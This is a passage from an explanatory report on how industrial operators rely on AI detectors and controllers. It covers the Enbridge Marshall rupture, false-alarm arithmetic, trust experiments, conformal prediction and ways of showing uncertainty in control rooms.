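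Their experience suggested column separation rather than a rupture. The second analyst said that column separation accounted for three of the five calls he received on a typical shift, which covered many pipelines. Few of the people involved had ever seen a rupture. They practised leaks on a simulator once a year, but it didn't produce MBS alarms, so they had no practice in responding to a genuine one. Enbridge had made the same mistake in 1991, when its staff attributed the signs of a rupture in Minnesota to column separation and instrument error, and kept pumping for more than an hour. The ten-minute rule dated from that accident, but by 2010 the staff had become used to exceeding it.

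The case is relevant to AI because many learned anomaly detectors, much like the MBS, predict what the readings should be and warn the operator when the real ones differ. These detectors can be unreliable when conditions differ from their training data (distribution shift), as the MBS was during column separation. Enbridge knew about that weakness, but engineers may not know which conditions make a learned model unreliable. Operators can then find a plausible excuse for dismissing almost any warning.

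### The arithmetic of false alarms

Even an accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms if faults are rare. Suppose a fault occurs in 1 of every 1,000 periods, and a detector catches 99% of faults and gives a false alarm in 2% of normal periods. Over 100,000 periods, the average results would be:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| No fault | 1,998 | 97,902 | 99,900 |
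| Total | 2,097 | 97,903 | 100,000 |

The share of alarms that are real, known as the positive predictive value, is

$$\frac{99}{99 + 1{,}998} \approx 4.7\%.$$

The detector is right in 98% of periods, but about 19 in every 20 alarms are false. Catching every fault would barely change this, because it would add only one real alarm to the 99. Cutting the false alarm rate from 2% to 0.1% would make about half the alarms real. A vendor who wants operators to pay attention to the warnings should therefore usually reduce false alarms first, as long as the detector doesn't start to miss many more faults.

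Real leak detectors may do even worse than this example. In Inside Climate News' *Enbridge Restarted Ruptured Oil Pipeline —Twice*, the pipeline safety expert Richard Kuprewicz says that 99 out of 100 leak alarms are false. This is his estimate, not a measured rate, but operators who face anything close to it will soon learn that they can ignore alarms and nearly always be right. Psychologists call this the cry-wolf effect.

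### When is it reasonable to ignore an alarm?

An alarm that is probably false is still worth checking if the expected saving exceeds the cost of the check, as with the recommendations in the previous section. When only 4.7% of alarms are real, the loss that a check would prevent has to be more than about 21 times the cost of checking. An operator could reasonably ignore such a detector if it warned only of slightly higher steam use, but not if it warned of a ruptured pipeline. As a crude estimate, suppose that the restarts at Marshall caused 81% of the $767 million cleanup cost, the same as their share of the spilled oil. Even a 5% chance of a leak would then have justified spending about $30 million to avoid the restarts, and sending someone to walk along the pipe would have cost a tiny fraction of that.

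As other evidence of a fault accumulates, operators should also become less willing to dismiss an alarm. In the example above, the odds of a fault after the first alarm are about 1 to 20. If an independent sign then appears that is 20 times as likely with a fault as without one, the odds become even. A second such sign raises the probability to about 95%.

Repeated alarms from the same software may add very little evidence, since one error in the model can cause them all. At Marshall, the missing oil was weak evidence of a leak at first, because a partly drained pipe takes time to refill. It became much stronger evidence once the 20 minutes had passed and the pressure still had not risen. The staff needed to look for signs of a leak that column separation would not produce. Instead, they treated each new alarm as another symptom of the column separation they had already diagnosed.

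Dismissing one alarm from a detector with a poor record may thus be a sensible use of an operator's time. It becomes under-reliance when the alarm is easy to check, the possible loss is large, or the usual explanation for a false alarm no longer fits the readings. This test is stricter than asking whether the alarm turned out to be real, but it is fairer because the operator can't know that beforehand. Plants can make the test easier to apply by grading alarms according to their probability and consequences, whereas Enbridge's control system used one sound for all of them.

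### Telling people how often a detector is wrong

Another option is to tell operators the false alarm rate. Knocton, Hunter and colleagues (2021) tested this in *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*. They recruited 70 volunteers at a Canadian university to look for mines in sonar images, half of which contained a mine. In some blocks of trials, an automated aid drew a rectangle around anything it classified as a mine.

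The aid was correct in 83% of trials at both settings. At the low setting, it gave false alarms in 12% of the images without a mine and missed 22% of the mines. At the high setting, it gave false alarms in 24% and missed 10%. The researchers told one group the setting in use and its false alarm rate, and left the other group to find out for themselves.

The informed group trusted the aid more. They were also about equally ready to report a mine at both settings, while the uninformed group reported mines more readily when the aid gave more false alarms. However, the informed group was no better than the uninformed group at telling mines from other objects.

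The experiment didn't produce a cry-wolf effect, probably because most of the aid's alarms were real. Based on the numbers of hits and false alarms, about 87% were real at the low setting and 79% at the high one. In a plant where only 5% of alarms are real, the same information might reduce trust instead.

How a plant states the figure would also matter. Operators who hear that a detector has a "2% false alarm rate" may well conclude that 98% of its alarms are real. Participants in this experiment were wrongly told to expect false alarms in 12% or 24% of all trials. Those were percentages of the trials without a mine, so the correct figures were 6% and 12%. It would be clearer to tell operators that about 1 alarm in 20 has been real over the past year, and what happened in those cases.

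### Is 70% reliability enough?

Designers sometimes want to know how reliable an aid must be to be worth installing. The usual figure is about 70%, from a 2007 analysis by Christopher Wickens and Stephen Dixon that pooled earlier experiments. *Understanding Is Key* (Balfe, Sharples and Wilson, 2018) summarises the finding as showing that automation below this level is "worse than useless."

The 70% threshold may be a reasonable warning about poor aids, but a plant can't assume that an aid above it will help. The reliability an aid needs depends on how well people do alone, as the break-even formula in the previous section shows. The participants in the mine experiment averaged 84% in their second block without the aid, and 81% and 82% with it, so they gained nothing from an aid that was right 83% of the time.

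Overall reliability is also a poor measure when faults are rare. The detector in the table above is 98% reliable, although nearly all its alarms are false. A broken detector that never raised an alarm would be 99.9% reliable. For rare faults, plant staff need to know how many faults the detector misses and how many of its alarms are real.

### How trust falls and recovers

Operators who have seen an AI controller fail may still distrust it after engineers have repaired it. *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (Lee, 1992) reports four of the classic experiments on this, in which participants chose between automatic and manual control of a simulated pasteurisation plant. In the first, trust fell when faults occurred and recovered after they ended. Both brief and continuous faults affected trust over several trials, so it lagged behind the controllers' performance.

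The second experiment compared people's trust in the controllers with their confidence in their own manual control. People generally let a controller run if they trusted it more than they trusted themselves, and took over if they didn't. Lee fitted a time-series model to track how people's ratings and choices changed from trial to trial. Trust, self-confidence and each person's general bias for or against automation together explained between 60.9% and 86.5% of the variation in the use of the three controllers. These figures are high for a psychology experiment, though some of the fit comes from the personal biases. A third experiment with different faults gave the same result.

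In *Trust in automation. Part II. Experimental studies of trust and human intervention* (1996), Muir and Moray similarly found that participants in a simulated process-control task used automation they trusted and took manual control from automation they distrusted. The more they trusted the automation, the less closely they monitored it. When researchers later rebuilt the task, participants used automatic control more than manual control, unlike those in the original experiments. The original results are therefore better evidence of a link between trust and use than of how often people today would choose manual control.

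An invented example shows why the lag matters. Suppose a controller deserves a trust rating of 80 out of 100 when it works and 40 when it is faulty. After each trial, the operator's trust moves 30% of the way towards the rating the controller deserved in it. Trust starts at 80, and the operator takes over when it drops below their self-confidence, which is 65. During a fault, trust falls to 68 after the first trial and about 60 after the second, so the operator leaves the faulty controller running for two trials before taking over.

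Engineers then repair the controller. If the operator can see that it would have performed well in the next trial, trust rises to about 66 and the operator switches back to it. If the controller is off and its screen is blank, trust stays at 60 and the operator continues by hand. Under-reliance can last indefinitely in this way, because the operator doesn't see the controller work. Over-reliance tends to correct itself when the operator eventually sees the controller fail, though the failure may do harm.

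A plant could address this by having a repaired controller display the moves it would have made while the operator runs the process manually, similar to the six months of recommendations at Yokkaichi before the AI took over the valves. The operator would not see how those moves would have affected the process, but an experienced operator can often tell whether a move is sensible.

Operators can also misjudge their own skill. An operator who overestimates it will take over from a controller that would have done better. The opposite mistake is possible too. According to Balfe and colleagues, participants in the pasteurisation experiments used unreliable automation when they could not manage the plant by hand, for example during faults. Operators whose manual skills have faded after years of AI control might also leave a controller running that they do not trust. A plant manager who saw only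 that the controller stayed on could easily assume that they trusted it.

### Why experienced operators intervene

Few studies have observed experienced operators overriding automation at work, and the companies that run the AI controllers described earlier have published almost no counts of overrides. The closest evidence comes from British railways. Balfe and colleagues observed 21 signallers, each with at least five years' experience of Automated Route Setting (ARS), software that uses the timetable and a set of algorithms to choose routes for trains. Signallers can turn ARS off completely, but they rarely do so outside extreme disruption. More often, they block it on one section of track or set a route before it does.

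The researchers watched each signaller for 90 minutes, recording his activity every five seconds. On average, signallers spent 9% of their time intervening, but individuals ranged from 1% to 19%, and one chose not to use ARS at all. Signallers differed even when they worked at the same desk at the same time of day with nearly identical traffic.

Signallers who intervened less were more likely to say that they trusted ARS, understood how it worked, and understood the reasons for its decisions. Unlike the participants in the laboratory experiments, signallers who monitored more closely did not report less trust. Signallers may regard monitoring as part of the job; none of them left the desk for more than three minutes.

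These comparisons involved very small groups, with eight signallers who intervened little and five who intervened a lot. The researchers compared answers to 19 statements across three kinds of activity, making 57 comparisons. About three would look significant by chance alone, but nine did. Some of the differences are therefore probably real, but it is hard to say which.

The study also does not show that better understanding leads people to intervene less. Signallers who leave the software alone may understand it better because they see more of how it works, and those who often step in may have seen it make more bad decisions. ARS does not show which route it will choose next, so signallers have to predict this from experience. If understanding reduces intervention, showing the next route in advance might prevent some unnecessary overrides.

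Balfe and colleagues call the interventions disuse of the automation, but they did not check whether the interventions made trains later or earlier. Overruling the software may be right when a signaller knows that a late train will soon block a junction, but may cause delays when done out of habit. To tell these cases apart, researchers would have to replay the same traffic in a simulator with and without each intervention. A plant with a good simulator could test its operators' overrides of AI in the same way.

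## How does an AI system estimate its own uncertainty?

An operator deciding whether to check a recommendation wants to know how likely that recommendation is to be wrong. The software's record over the past year is only a rough guide, so some systems calculate an uncertainty for each output. Because this calculation relies on the same past data as the output, it tends to work well while the plant runs as it did before and badly when operating conditions change.

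### Noise and ignorance

Suppose a model forecasts the temperature on one of the distillation column's trays ten minutes ahead. Even an excellent model will be slightly wrong, because boiling is turbulent and thermometer readings are noisy. Statisticians call this aleatoric uncertainty. If the plant buys feed containing a component the column has never processed, the model has no basis for predicting how the tray will respond. This is epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of knowledge.

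According to *Probabilistic Machine Learning for Uncertainty-Aware Diagnosis of Industrial Systems* (Mohammadi, Krysander and colleagues, 2025), a fault detector should respond differently to noisy readings and unfamiliar conditions. Its diagnosis can still be sound when readings are noisy, but it should tolerate larger deviations before raising an alarm. If conditions are unfamiliar, it should withhold the diagnosis.

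An extra measurement can reduce aleatoric uncertainty, as *JUCAL* (2026) points out, although textbooks often call this kind irreducible. If unmeasured swings in the feed cause much of the scatter in tray temperature, an analyser on the feed line would make that part predictable. Textbooks also often say that more data removes epistemic uncertainty, but Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proves that more data of the same kind can leave it unchanged. Ten more years of data on the old feed may not reduce the model's uncertainty about the new one, while a day's trial of the new feed might resolve it.

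*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) argues that researchers use "aleatoric" and "epistemic" for more concepts than two terms can cover. A plant can avoid much of this dispute by asking what would reduce the uncertainty, because the answer determines whether to pay for a better thermometer or a trial run.

### Disagreement among models

An ensemble is a set of models that engineers train on the same data from different random starting points. The models usually agree where the data determine the answer and may diverge elsewhere. If each of $M$ models predicts a mean $\mu_m$ and a variance $\sigma_m^2$, and $\bar\mu$ is the average of the means, the total variance is

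$$\sigma^2 = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sigma_m^2 + \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}(\mu_m-\bar\mu)^2.$$

The first term is the average noise predicted by the models, and the second measures how much their predictions differ. Engineers use the second term as an estimate of epistemic uncertainty.

Suppose three models predict a product flow of 100, 102 and 110 kg an hour. Their average is 104, so the second term is

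$$\frac{(-4)^2+(-2)^2+6^2}{3} = \frac{56}{3} \approx 18.7.$$

If each model also predicts noise with a variance of 9, the total variance is 27.7 and the standard deviation is about 5.3 kg an hour. Disagreement between the models contributes 18.7 of that variance, or about two-thirds. Without the third model, it would contribute only 1.

Mohammadi and colleagues built a fault detector on this formula. If the models' forecasts differ too much from one another, the detector reports "out of range" and makes no diagnosis. Otherwise it reports a fault when the real reading differs from the forecast by more than 2.58 standard deviations. The team compared it with a detector that used a fixed threshold and had no check for unfamiliar conditions. The tests used a simulated pair of water tanks, a truck's exhaust-treatment unit in a workshop and a petrol engine on a test bench.

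| | False alarms, fixed threshold | False alarms, ensemble | Missed faults, fixed threshold | Missed faults, ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water tanks | 4.3% | 1.2% | 14.2% | 16.8% |
| Truck exhaust | 15.0% | 3.7% | 36.5% | 50.9% |
| Petrol engine | 2.5% | 0.5% | 34.6% | 38.4% |

False alarms fell sharply on all three systems, but missed faults rose. A real fault also produces unfamiliar readings, so the check that suppresses false alarms can also suppress genuine ones. These results are for the whole detector, which combines several tests. On the water tanks, the individual tests missed 43.8% of the faults they should have caught, up from 21.1%, but an alarm from any one of them was enough for the detector to rule out normal operation.

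A plant that adopts such a detector has to decide what operators should do when it reports "out of range". At Marshall, staff took a warning that the leak detector was unreliable as assurance that there was no leak. A control room could easily treat "out of range" the same way, so sending someone to look would be safer.

Ensembles can also miss uncertainty. Mohammadi and colleagues acknowledge that a strange value may cause no disagreement if that reading had little influence on the models during training. Young shows that disagreement can fall almost to zero while the ignorance remains. In one experiment, eight small networks predicted an outcome that depended on a hidden fact, and their data contained no information about that fact. The true epistemic uncertainty stayed at 0.368 nats (a unit of information), but disagreement fell from 0.231 to 0.00035 as training continued.

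The networks had all learned that the outcome could go either way. That was correct, so their total uncertainty was about right, but the formula above would attribute nearly all of it to noise. Plant staff who relied on this result would see no point in a trial run. Young constructed the case to illustrate this problem, and real ensembles may do better, but it is a reason for caution about any controller that uses disagreement to reject risky actions, as the one at Trane's sites did.

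### Checking a confidence score

A decision aid that warns of flooding usually gives a confidence score rather than a range. To check whether the scores are calibrated, engineers group past forecasts by score and compare each group's average score with how often flooding followed. The results for 1,000 forecasts might look like this (the figures are invented).

| Score | Forecasts | Average score | Flooding followed | Gap |
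|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–20% | 600 | 8% | 9% | 1 point |
| 20–40% | 150 | 30% | 26% | 4 points |
| 40–60% | 100 | 50% | 42% | 8 points |
| 60–80% | 90 | 70% | 50% | 20 points |
| 80–100% | 60 | 90% | 65% | 25 points |

The average gap, weighted by the number of forecasts in each group, is 5.3 points. Engineers call this the expected calibration error, and it looks small here only because most of the forecasts gave a low chance of flooding. The high scores, which an operator is most likely to act on, are far too high. The last group has just 60 forecasts, so chance could shift its observed rate of 65% by about 12 points either way, but even the top of that range is well below 90%.

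Engineers can correct the scores by displaying 65% where the model calculates 90%, then check the new scores on fresh data. But calibration alone doesn't make a score useful. The column flooded after 219 of these 1,000 forecasts, so an aid that displayed 22% every time would be almost perfectly calibrated but wouldn't help operators tell when flooding was more likely.

### Conformal prediction

For a numerical forecast, the operator needs a prediction interval. Conformal prediction can use any model's past errors to build one around its output. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Time Series Forecasting* (Stocker, Małgorzewicz and colleagues, 2025) describes the common "split" version, which works as follows for the tray temperature.

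1. Divide the past data into two parts and train the model on one of them.
2. Run the model on the other part and record the size of each error, ignoring its sign. Suppose there are 99 errors.
3. Sort the errors from smallest to largest.
4. For a 90% target, multiply 0.9 by the number of errors plus one, which gives 90, and take the 90th smallest error. Suppose it is 2.4°C.
5. Make each new interval the forecast ± 2.4°C. A forecast of 78.0°C gets an interval from 75.6 to 80.4°C.

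The next forecast will produce a hundredth error. If that error is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all 100, it has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest, which would make it no larger than 2.4°C. The errors don't have to follow a bell curve, and the model doesn't have to be good, although a poor model gets wider intervals.

The argument requires exchangeability, which means that shuffling the old and new data together would not change their joint probabilities. *Distribution-Free Process Monitoring with Conformal Prediction* (2025) likens this to a stable process that is under control. Plant data rarely meet the condition exactly, because one high temperature reading tends to be followed by another. This dependence is a less serious problem than distribution shift, and Stocker and colleagues show that the guarantee still holds approximately if the dependence fades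 quickly and the process is otherwise stable.

Even with exchangeable data, the guarantee holds only on average over all cases. *An Information Theoretic Perspective on Conformal Prediction* (2024) calls this marginal coverage and contrasts it with conditional coverage, a stronger guarantee that would have to hold in each situation. If the column is steady 90% of the time and the interval is right in 95% of those cases, it can be right in only 45% of the remaining cases and still reach 90% overall. An operator who reads "90%" during an upset could then greatly overestimate the interval's reliability.

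The guarantee also holds only on average across the sets of past errors the engineers could have collected. A formula in *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage* (Gui, Barber and Ma, 2026) implies that the average difference between true coverage and 90% is at most about 6 percentage points with 99 past errors, and at most about half a point with 9,999.

One improvement is to calibrate each operating condition separately. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) includes a version of this called Mondrian conformal prediction. Another is to divide each past error by the ensemble's standard deviation at the time. If the 90th smallest ratio is 1.8, the interval is ±1.8°C when the standard deviation is 1°C and ±5.4°C when it is 3°C. The interval widens when the models disagree, but it can still be too narrow when they agree and are all wrong.

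### Forecasting a hydrogen leak

A safety application shows how these methods perform with little data. *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin, 2026) describes a decision aid for hydrogen bunkering, the transfer of fuel from shore to ship. Hydrogen can burn once it makes up about 4% of the air, and an independent emergency shutdown triggers at that limit. The aid is meant to let operators act earlier, for example by slowing the transfer or increasing ventilation.

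The aid first uses seven neural networks to estimate the leak rate from the first ten seconds of sensor readings. It then passes the average of their estimates to a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts similar outputs for similar inputs and whose predictions are usually less certain for inputs far from its training data. The Gaussian process forecasts the hydrogen concentration at any point in the space and gives an uncertainty for each forecast.

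The data came from releases in a channel 5.8 metres long with up to 29 sensors, not from a ship. The 22 experiments and 10 computer simulations covered 26 distinct cases, because six of the simulations reproduced experiments. The researchers checked the intervals on 14,694 readings from four tests held back from training.

| Stated coverage | Observed coverage | Average width, in percentage points of hydrogen |
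|---|---|---|
| 50% | 88.3% | 4.4 |
| 80% | 97.4% | 8.4 |
| 90% | 98.7% | 10.8 |
| 95% | 99.0% | 12.8 |
| 99% | 99.3% | 16.6 |

The uncertainty estimates are less well calibrated than Flehmig and colleagues claim. Intervals that should have held half the readings held 88% of them, so most of the intervals are much too wide. The researchers argue that too wide is safer than too narrow, and results from an alternative version of their model support this. For that version, the researchers assumed bell-shaped errors on a logarithmic scale, and its narrow intervals often missed the true value in large leaks, where data were scarce.

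Excess width has a cost too, because an interval nearly 13 points wide often can't tell an operator whether the concentration will stay below 4%. The "50%" interval held almost as many readings as a 90% interval should, at less than half the width of the interval labelled 90%. Relabelling the intervals would therefore have made them much more informative, at least on these tests. (The average reading in the test data was 10% hydrogen, so the widths may differ at the lower concentrations where operators would have to decide.)

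Large leaks are the bigger concern because the networks severely underestimated those above 1 gram a second, for which they had few examples. The second stage treats their estimate as the true rate, so its interval can be centred on too low a concentration when the danger is greatest. The researchers appear to have measured coverage with the true leak rate, which nobody would know during a real leak. When the forecast used the estimated rate instead, its average error rose from 1.8 to 2.5 percentage points of hydrogen.

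When uncertainty is high, Flehmig and colleagues advise operators to act conservatively and trigger a safety barrier rather than wait. That is sensible where the barrier causes little disruption and is clearly safe, as extra ventilation usually is. But if the intervals are nearly always wide, operators will be triggering barriers nearly all the time, and the advice doesn't help when a forecast is too low but its stated uncertainty is small. Disagreement among the seven networks is meant to flag unreliable leak estimates, but the researchers don't report how many of the badly underestimated leaks it would have caught. They describe the system as a proof of concept and did not test it with operators.

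### Why estimates fail when they matter most

An uncertainty estimate is most valuable in unusual conditions, such as the large hydrogen leaks, but these conditions also provide the fewest past errors to learn from.

Sensor drift can make uncertainty estimates unreliable. If a thermometer reads 0.1°C lower each week, it will be 1°C too low after ten weeks. Every model in an ensemble receives the same plausible reading, so the models may still agree. If engineers check the forecasts against the same thermometer, the intervals may appear to contain 90% of the actual temperatures, even though the readings used for the check are wrong. Laboratory samples or a second instrument would reveal the problem.

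New feedstock can shift all the errors in one direction. If the errors follow a bell curve and 90% of them lie within 2.4°C, a feed that makes the tray 2°C hotter than forecast cuts the coverage of the ±2.4°C interval to about 61%, but the screen would still show 90%. If the column has handled the new mixture before, but less often, engineers can give more weight to past errors from similar conditions. They can't do this for a feed with no precedent, because there are no past errors to weight. *Conformal Prediction for Distribution-to-Distribution Regression* (2026) notes that weighting keeps the guarantee only if the weights are correct and the relation between inputs and outputs hasn't changed.

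An AI controller creates a further problem by choosing actions on the basis of its own forecasts. Suppose it compares ten settings that would all use the same energy, and that its ten forecasts have independent errors. It picks the setting with the lowest forecast, which is usually the one with the most optimistic error. For a setting picked at random, a symmetric 90% interval falls entirely below the true value 5% of the time. For the setting that the controller picks, the interval contains the true value only if none of the ten forecasts was that optimistic, which has a probability of

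$$0.95^{10} \approx 60\%.$$

Penalising uncertain forecasts, as the cooling controller did, reduces this effect but may not remove it. A controller that keeps learning also changes the operating conditions, so they differ from those under which engineers collected the past errors. *CAS* (2026), a study of AI search agents, describes this as a severe distribution shift that violates the assumption behind ordinary conformal prediction.

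The average guarantee is least reliable for rare faults. If faults occupy 1% of operating hours, a 90% interval can miss the true value in every one of those hours and still meet its target. Calibrating separately for faults requires at least 9 past errors for a 90% interval and 99 for a 99% interval. At those minimums, the largest recorded error sets the interval's width. Few plants have records of the same column flooding 99 times, so the errors would have to come from a simulator, whose faults may differ from real ones.

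### Intervals that adapt

Researchers have tried several ways to keep conformal intervals useful as conditions change. The simplest are to give recent errors more weight or to drop old ones. Adaptive conformal inference (ACI), which Gibbs and Candès introduced in 2021, adjusts the intervals according to whether they have been right. In the version that Gui and colleagues analyse, an interval of $\pm q_t$ changes after each outcome by the rule

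$$q_{t+1} = q_t + \eta\,(e_t - \alpha),$$

where $e_t$ is 1 if the interval missed and 0 if it didn't, $\alpha$ is the target share of misses, and $\eta$ sets the size of the steps. With a target of 10% misses and $\eta = 0.5$°C, each miss widens the interval by 0.45°C on either side and each success narrows it by 0.05°C. One miss therefore balances nine successes, which is why the coverage settles at 90%.

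This works without exchangeability. If errors never exceed 10°C, the number of misses can differ from the target by at most

$$\frac{10 + 0.5}{0.5} = 21,$$

however the process changes. Over 1,000 forecasts, that puts the coverage within 2.1 points of 90%. Over 100 forecasts it allows a gap of 21 points, which is hardly a guarantee at all.

*Green SARC* (2026), an example from outside industry, forecasts the resources used by AI agents. It calibrated a fixed limit on short conversations and then applied it to long ones. The limit covered 98.8% of cases instead of 90%, so it was needlessly cautious, while an adaptive limit brought coverage back to 90.0%.

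No adaptive method can guarantee that the next interval will be right. *Anytime Valid Conformal Prediction on Streaming Time Series* (2026) explains that an unexpected shift can make a miss almost certain, because the software has to set the interval before the outcome is known. In the example above, if the interval starts at ±2.4°C, a severe upset could cause 17 misses in a row before the interval became wide enough to cover any possible error. With one forecast a minute, the misses would last 17 minutes, and a flooding column may trip well before then.

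Delay makes this worse, because nobody can tell whether a ten-minute forecast was right until ten minutes later, and laboratory results may take hours. El Halabi and Brandt (2026), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback*, show that with a delay of ten steps the usual method behaves like ten separate sequences, each of which learns only from every tenth outcome. If each step is one minute, five corrections in one sequence take 50 minutes instead of five. They suggest comparing the delay with how long a disturbance affects the errors. If purity results take four hours and a typical disturbance lasts one, the correction arrives after the disturbance has ended. In their simulations, the ratio of the two predicted performance well for one simple kind of disturbance and less well for others.

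Larger steps adapt faster, but they also make the intervals fluctuate even when the process is steady. Gui and colleagues prove that some of this is unavoidable. In a stable process, forcing the long-run average coverage towards its target faster than in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$, where $T$ is the number of forecasts, makes coverage at individual moments less accurate. *Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* (2025) instead changes how the intervals use past errors, but its guarantee also holds only in the long run.

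For a plant, the most promising idea may be to recognise the operating condition directly. Sun and Yu (2025), in *Conformal Prediction for Time-series Forecasting with Change Points*, combine adaptive intervals with a model that predicts which underlying state the process is in. They report better coverage and faster adaptation than existing methods on six synthetic and real datasets. On the column, such a system might use one set of errors for steady running and another for the hours after a feed change. It would still be less reliable in a condition absent from its data.

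### A good forecast or a good action?

A controller that uses reinforcement learning has to evaluate actions as well as forecast readings. The value $Q(s,a)$ that it learns for each action depends on both immediate and later rewards, so the value can be very uncertain even when a forecast is not. For example, the controller may predict the tray temperature ten minutes after a steam cut to within half a degree, but be unable to predict reliably whether the column will drift off specification three hours later.

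A forecast can be vague even when the need to act is obvious. If the column's pressure is forecast to reach somewhere between 8 and 12 bar and the trip is set at 7, the controller needs to cut steam, because even the lowest forecast is above the trip. To choose between actions, the controller needs to estimate how likely one is to be better than the other.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
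| Cut steam by 2% | 50 | 60 | 70 |
| Cut steam by 4% | 48 | 58 | 68 |

The models' estimates of both values vary widely, with a standard deviation of about 8, but every model rates the smaller cut 2 points higher. If the second row were 53, 59 and 65, the estimates for the larger cut would vary less, but one of the three models would rate the larger cut higher. A controller that reported only the uncertainty of each value would show less uncertainty in the second case, even though it is less clear which cut is better.

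Uncertainty about actions is also harder to check. Engineers can compare temperature forecasts with later thermometer readings and use the errors to build a conformal interval. But after a 2% cut, they can't observe what a 4% cut would have done. An action's value also depends on what the controller does next, which changes as it learns. $Q$ measures only the reward that engineers defined, so the models may agree perfectly on an action's value even if that reward gives too little weight to, say, valve wear.

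The daily alternation in DeepMind's trial with Trane partly made up for the missing comparison, but it could not show whether any particular action was right.

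## How can uncertainty be shown in a control room?

Even a good uncertainty estimate is of little use to an operator who can't read it while watching several other screens. In EXPLAIN, a research project on making industrial AI easier to understand, companies including ABB and the Swedish pulp producer Södra worked with European universities to design displays of how uncertain a prediction was. Operators found these hard to interpret, according to *Designing for Uncertainty in AI* (Ljungberg and Kjellberg, 2026), a master's thesis at Chalmers University of Technology that set out to improve on them.

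Uncertainty may be hard to show partly because the word covers several questions. An operator might want to know how far off a temperature forecast could be, which of three faults is most likely, or whether to use the software at all today, and no single display shows all of this.

### Eight formats

| Format | Question it answers | Likely misreading | Attention it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage ("flooding: 70%") | How likely is this event? | The operator is unsure what the 70% refers to, or treats it as a yes | A glance for one, much more for several |
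| Verbal category ("flooding likely") | Roughly how likely is it? | Two operators attach different probabilities to the same word | Very little |
| Interval or fan around a trend line | How far off could the forecast be? | The edges look like hard limits | Some, to compare the edges with the plant's limits |
| Blur around a trend line | Roughly how far off could it be? | The blur looks like decoration | A glance for an impression, longer to read off a value |
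| Set of possible diagnoses | Which causes are still plausible? | The first on the list is the answer, or nothing else is possible | A lot, because the operator has to tell the causes apart |
| Graded alarm | How seriously should I take this alarm? | The lowest level means "ignore" | Little, if each level has its own response |
| Past accuracy ("right in 14 of 20 similar cases") | How well has this worked before? | A yearly average applies to today's conditions | Some, to judge whether the past cases are similar |
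| Refusal to recommend | Can I use the software now? | Nothing is wrong with the plant | Little to read, but the operator must diagnose alone |

The attention costs are judgements rather than measurements, and so are some of the misreadings. (A fan is a set of intervals, one inside another, that usually widen as the forecast looks further ahead.)

The evidence on words and numbers is better. People disagree about what probability a word like "probably" stands for, according to a review cited by Marusich, Files and colleagues in *Trust Calibration for Joint Human/AI Decision-making in Dynamic and Uncertain Contexts*, a position paper from the US Army Research Laboratory. A plant can define "likely" as 70% or more, but this helps only if everyone who reads the screen remembers the definition. Numbers are more precise, though people struggle to take in many at once.

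A display also has to state which event a percentage refers to. "Confidence: 90%" beside a temperature forecast could mean that the forecast is probably within a degree, or that the column will probably stay below its limit. Even when the event is clear, people tend to respond more favourably to positive wording, such as "90% chance of no trip", than to the equivalent "10% chance of a trip". Ljungberg and Kjellberg cite research that recommends showing both.

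The familiar shaded band may not be the best way to show uncertainty on a trend line. Ljungberg and Kjellberg describe a study in which Karagappa and colleagues compared forecast displays for public dashboards about epidemics. Coloured markers did worst, and shaded bands had no significant advantage. In a follow-up, people performed better with circular symbols than with blur or overlapping bands. This ranking may not carry over to control rooms, because watching a column is a different task from reading an epidemic curve. People often take a forecast to be more exact than it is when its uncertainty isn't shown, as Kay and colleagues found with a public transport app.

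Operators can probably learn to read most of these formats. Marusich and colleagues describe an experiment in which people made choices using uncertain bus arrival times and received feedback. Their average performance improved over time, though this may have come from better strategies rather than better reading of the display. Even so, if operators find a new plot confusing the first time they see it, that is weak evidence of how they would do after a month, and the same applies to the complaints about EXPLAIN's displays.

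A set of diagnoses is useful mainly for deciding what to check. Suppose the pressure difference across the column is rising and the software lists flooding, fouled trays and a failed pressure sensor. If the tray temperatures are normal, the sensor is the most likely cause. Even a list that contains the true cause in 90% of cases may often miss rare faults, so the screen needs a "something else" entry.

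When a decision aid withholds a forecast, its message should include an instruction, or operators may take the message as reassurance, as the staff did at Marshall. "No forecast: feed outside past range, take a laboratory sample" would be harder to misread. Designers should also check when forecasts are withheld. Even if this happens in only 3% of hours, those could be the hours when the operator is busiest and most wants advice.

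### How many alarm levels are useful?

An ordinary alarm is either on or off, while a likelihood alarm has at least three states, such as normal, a yellow warning for a possible fault and a red alarm for a probable one. Many plants already have "high" and "high-high" alarms, but those indicate how far a reading has moved, not how likely a fault is.

The detector from the earlier example, with 99 real alarms and 1,998 false ones, shows what grading can do. Suppose the software can sort its alarms by strength of evidence:

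| | Real | False | Share real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 80 | 120 | 40% |
| Yellow | 19 | 1,878 | 1% |
| All alarms | 99 | 1,998 | 4.7% |

The detector catches the same faults as before, but the operator now has 200 alarms that need an immediate response and 1,897 yellow ones that can usually wait for a quick look at the trends. Operators may stop looking at the yellow alarms altogether, even though these include 19 of the 99 detected faults.

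Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk report in *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems* that research suggests the extra information in three-stage alarms (counting "normal" as a stage) can guide people's responses and make their decisions more accurate. The case for a fourth stage is less clear. In *Do We Really Need More Stages?*, Zirk, Wiczorek and Manzey (2020) raise the possibility that people treat a four-stage alarm as an ordinary two-stage one, responding one way to the lower two stages and another way to the upper two.

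A sensible rule is to add an alarm level only if it calls for a different action. If yellow means "check the trends within ten minutes" and red means "cut the steam, then check", an orange level would need its own instruction. Plants can also make alarms easier to verify. Wiczorek, Balaud and Manzey (2015) treat grading and access to information for checking an alarm as two remedies for the cry-wolf effect, and a plant can use both. For example, a yellow flooding alarm could open the pressure and temperature trends that would confirm it.

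### When to start bleaching

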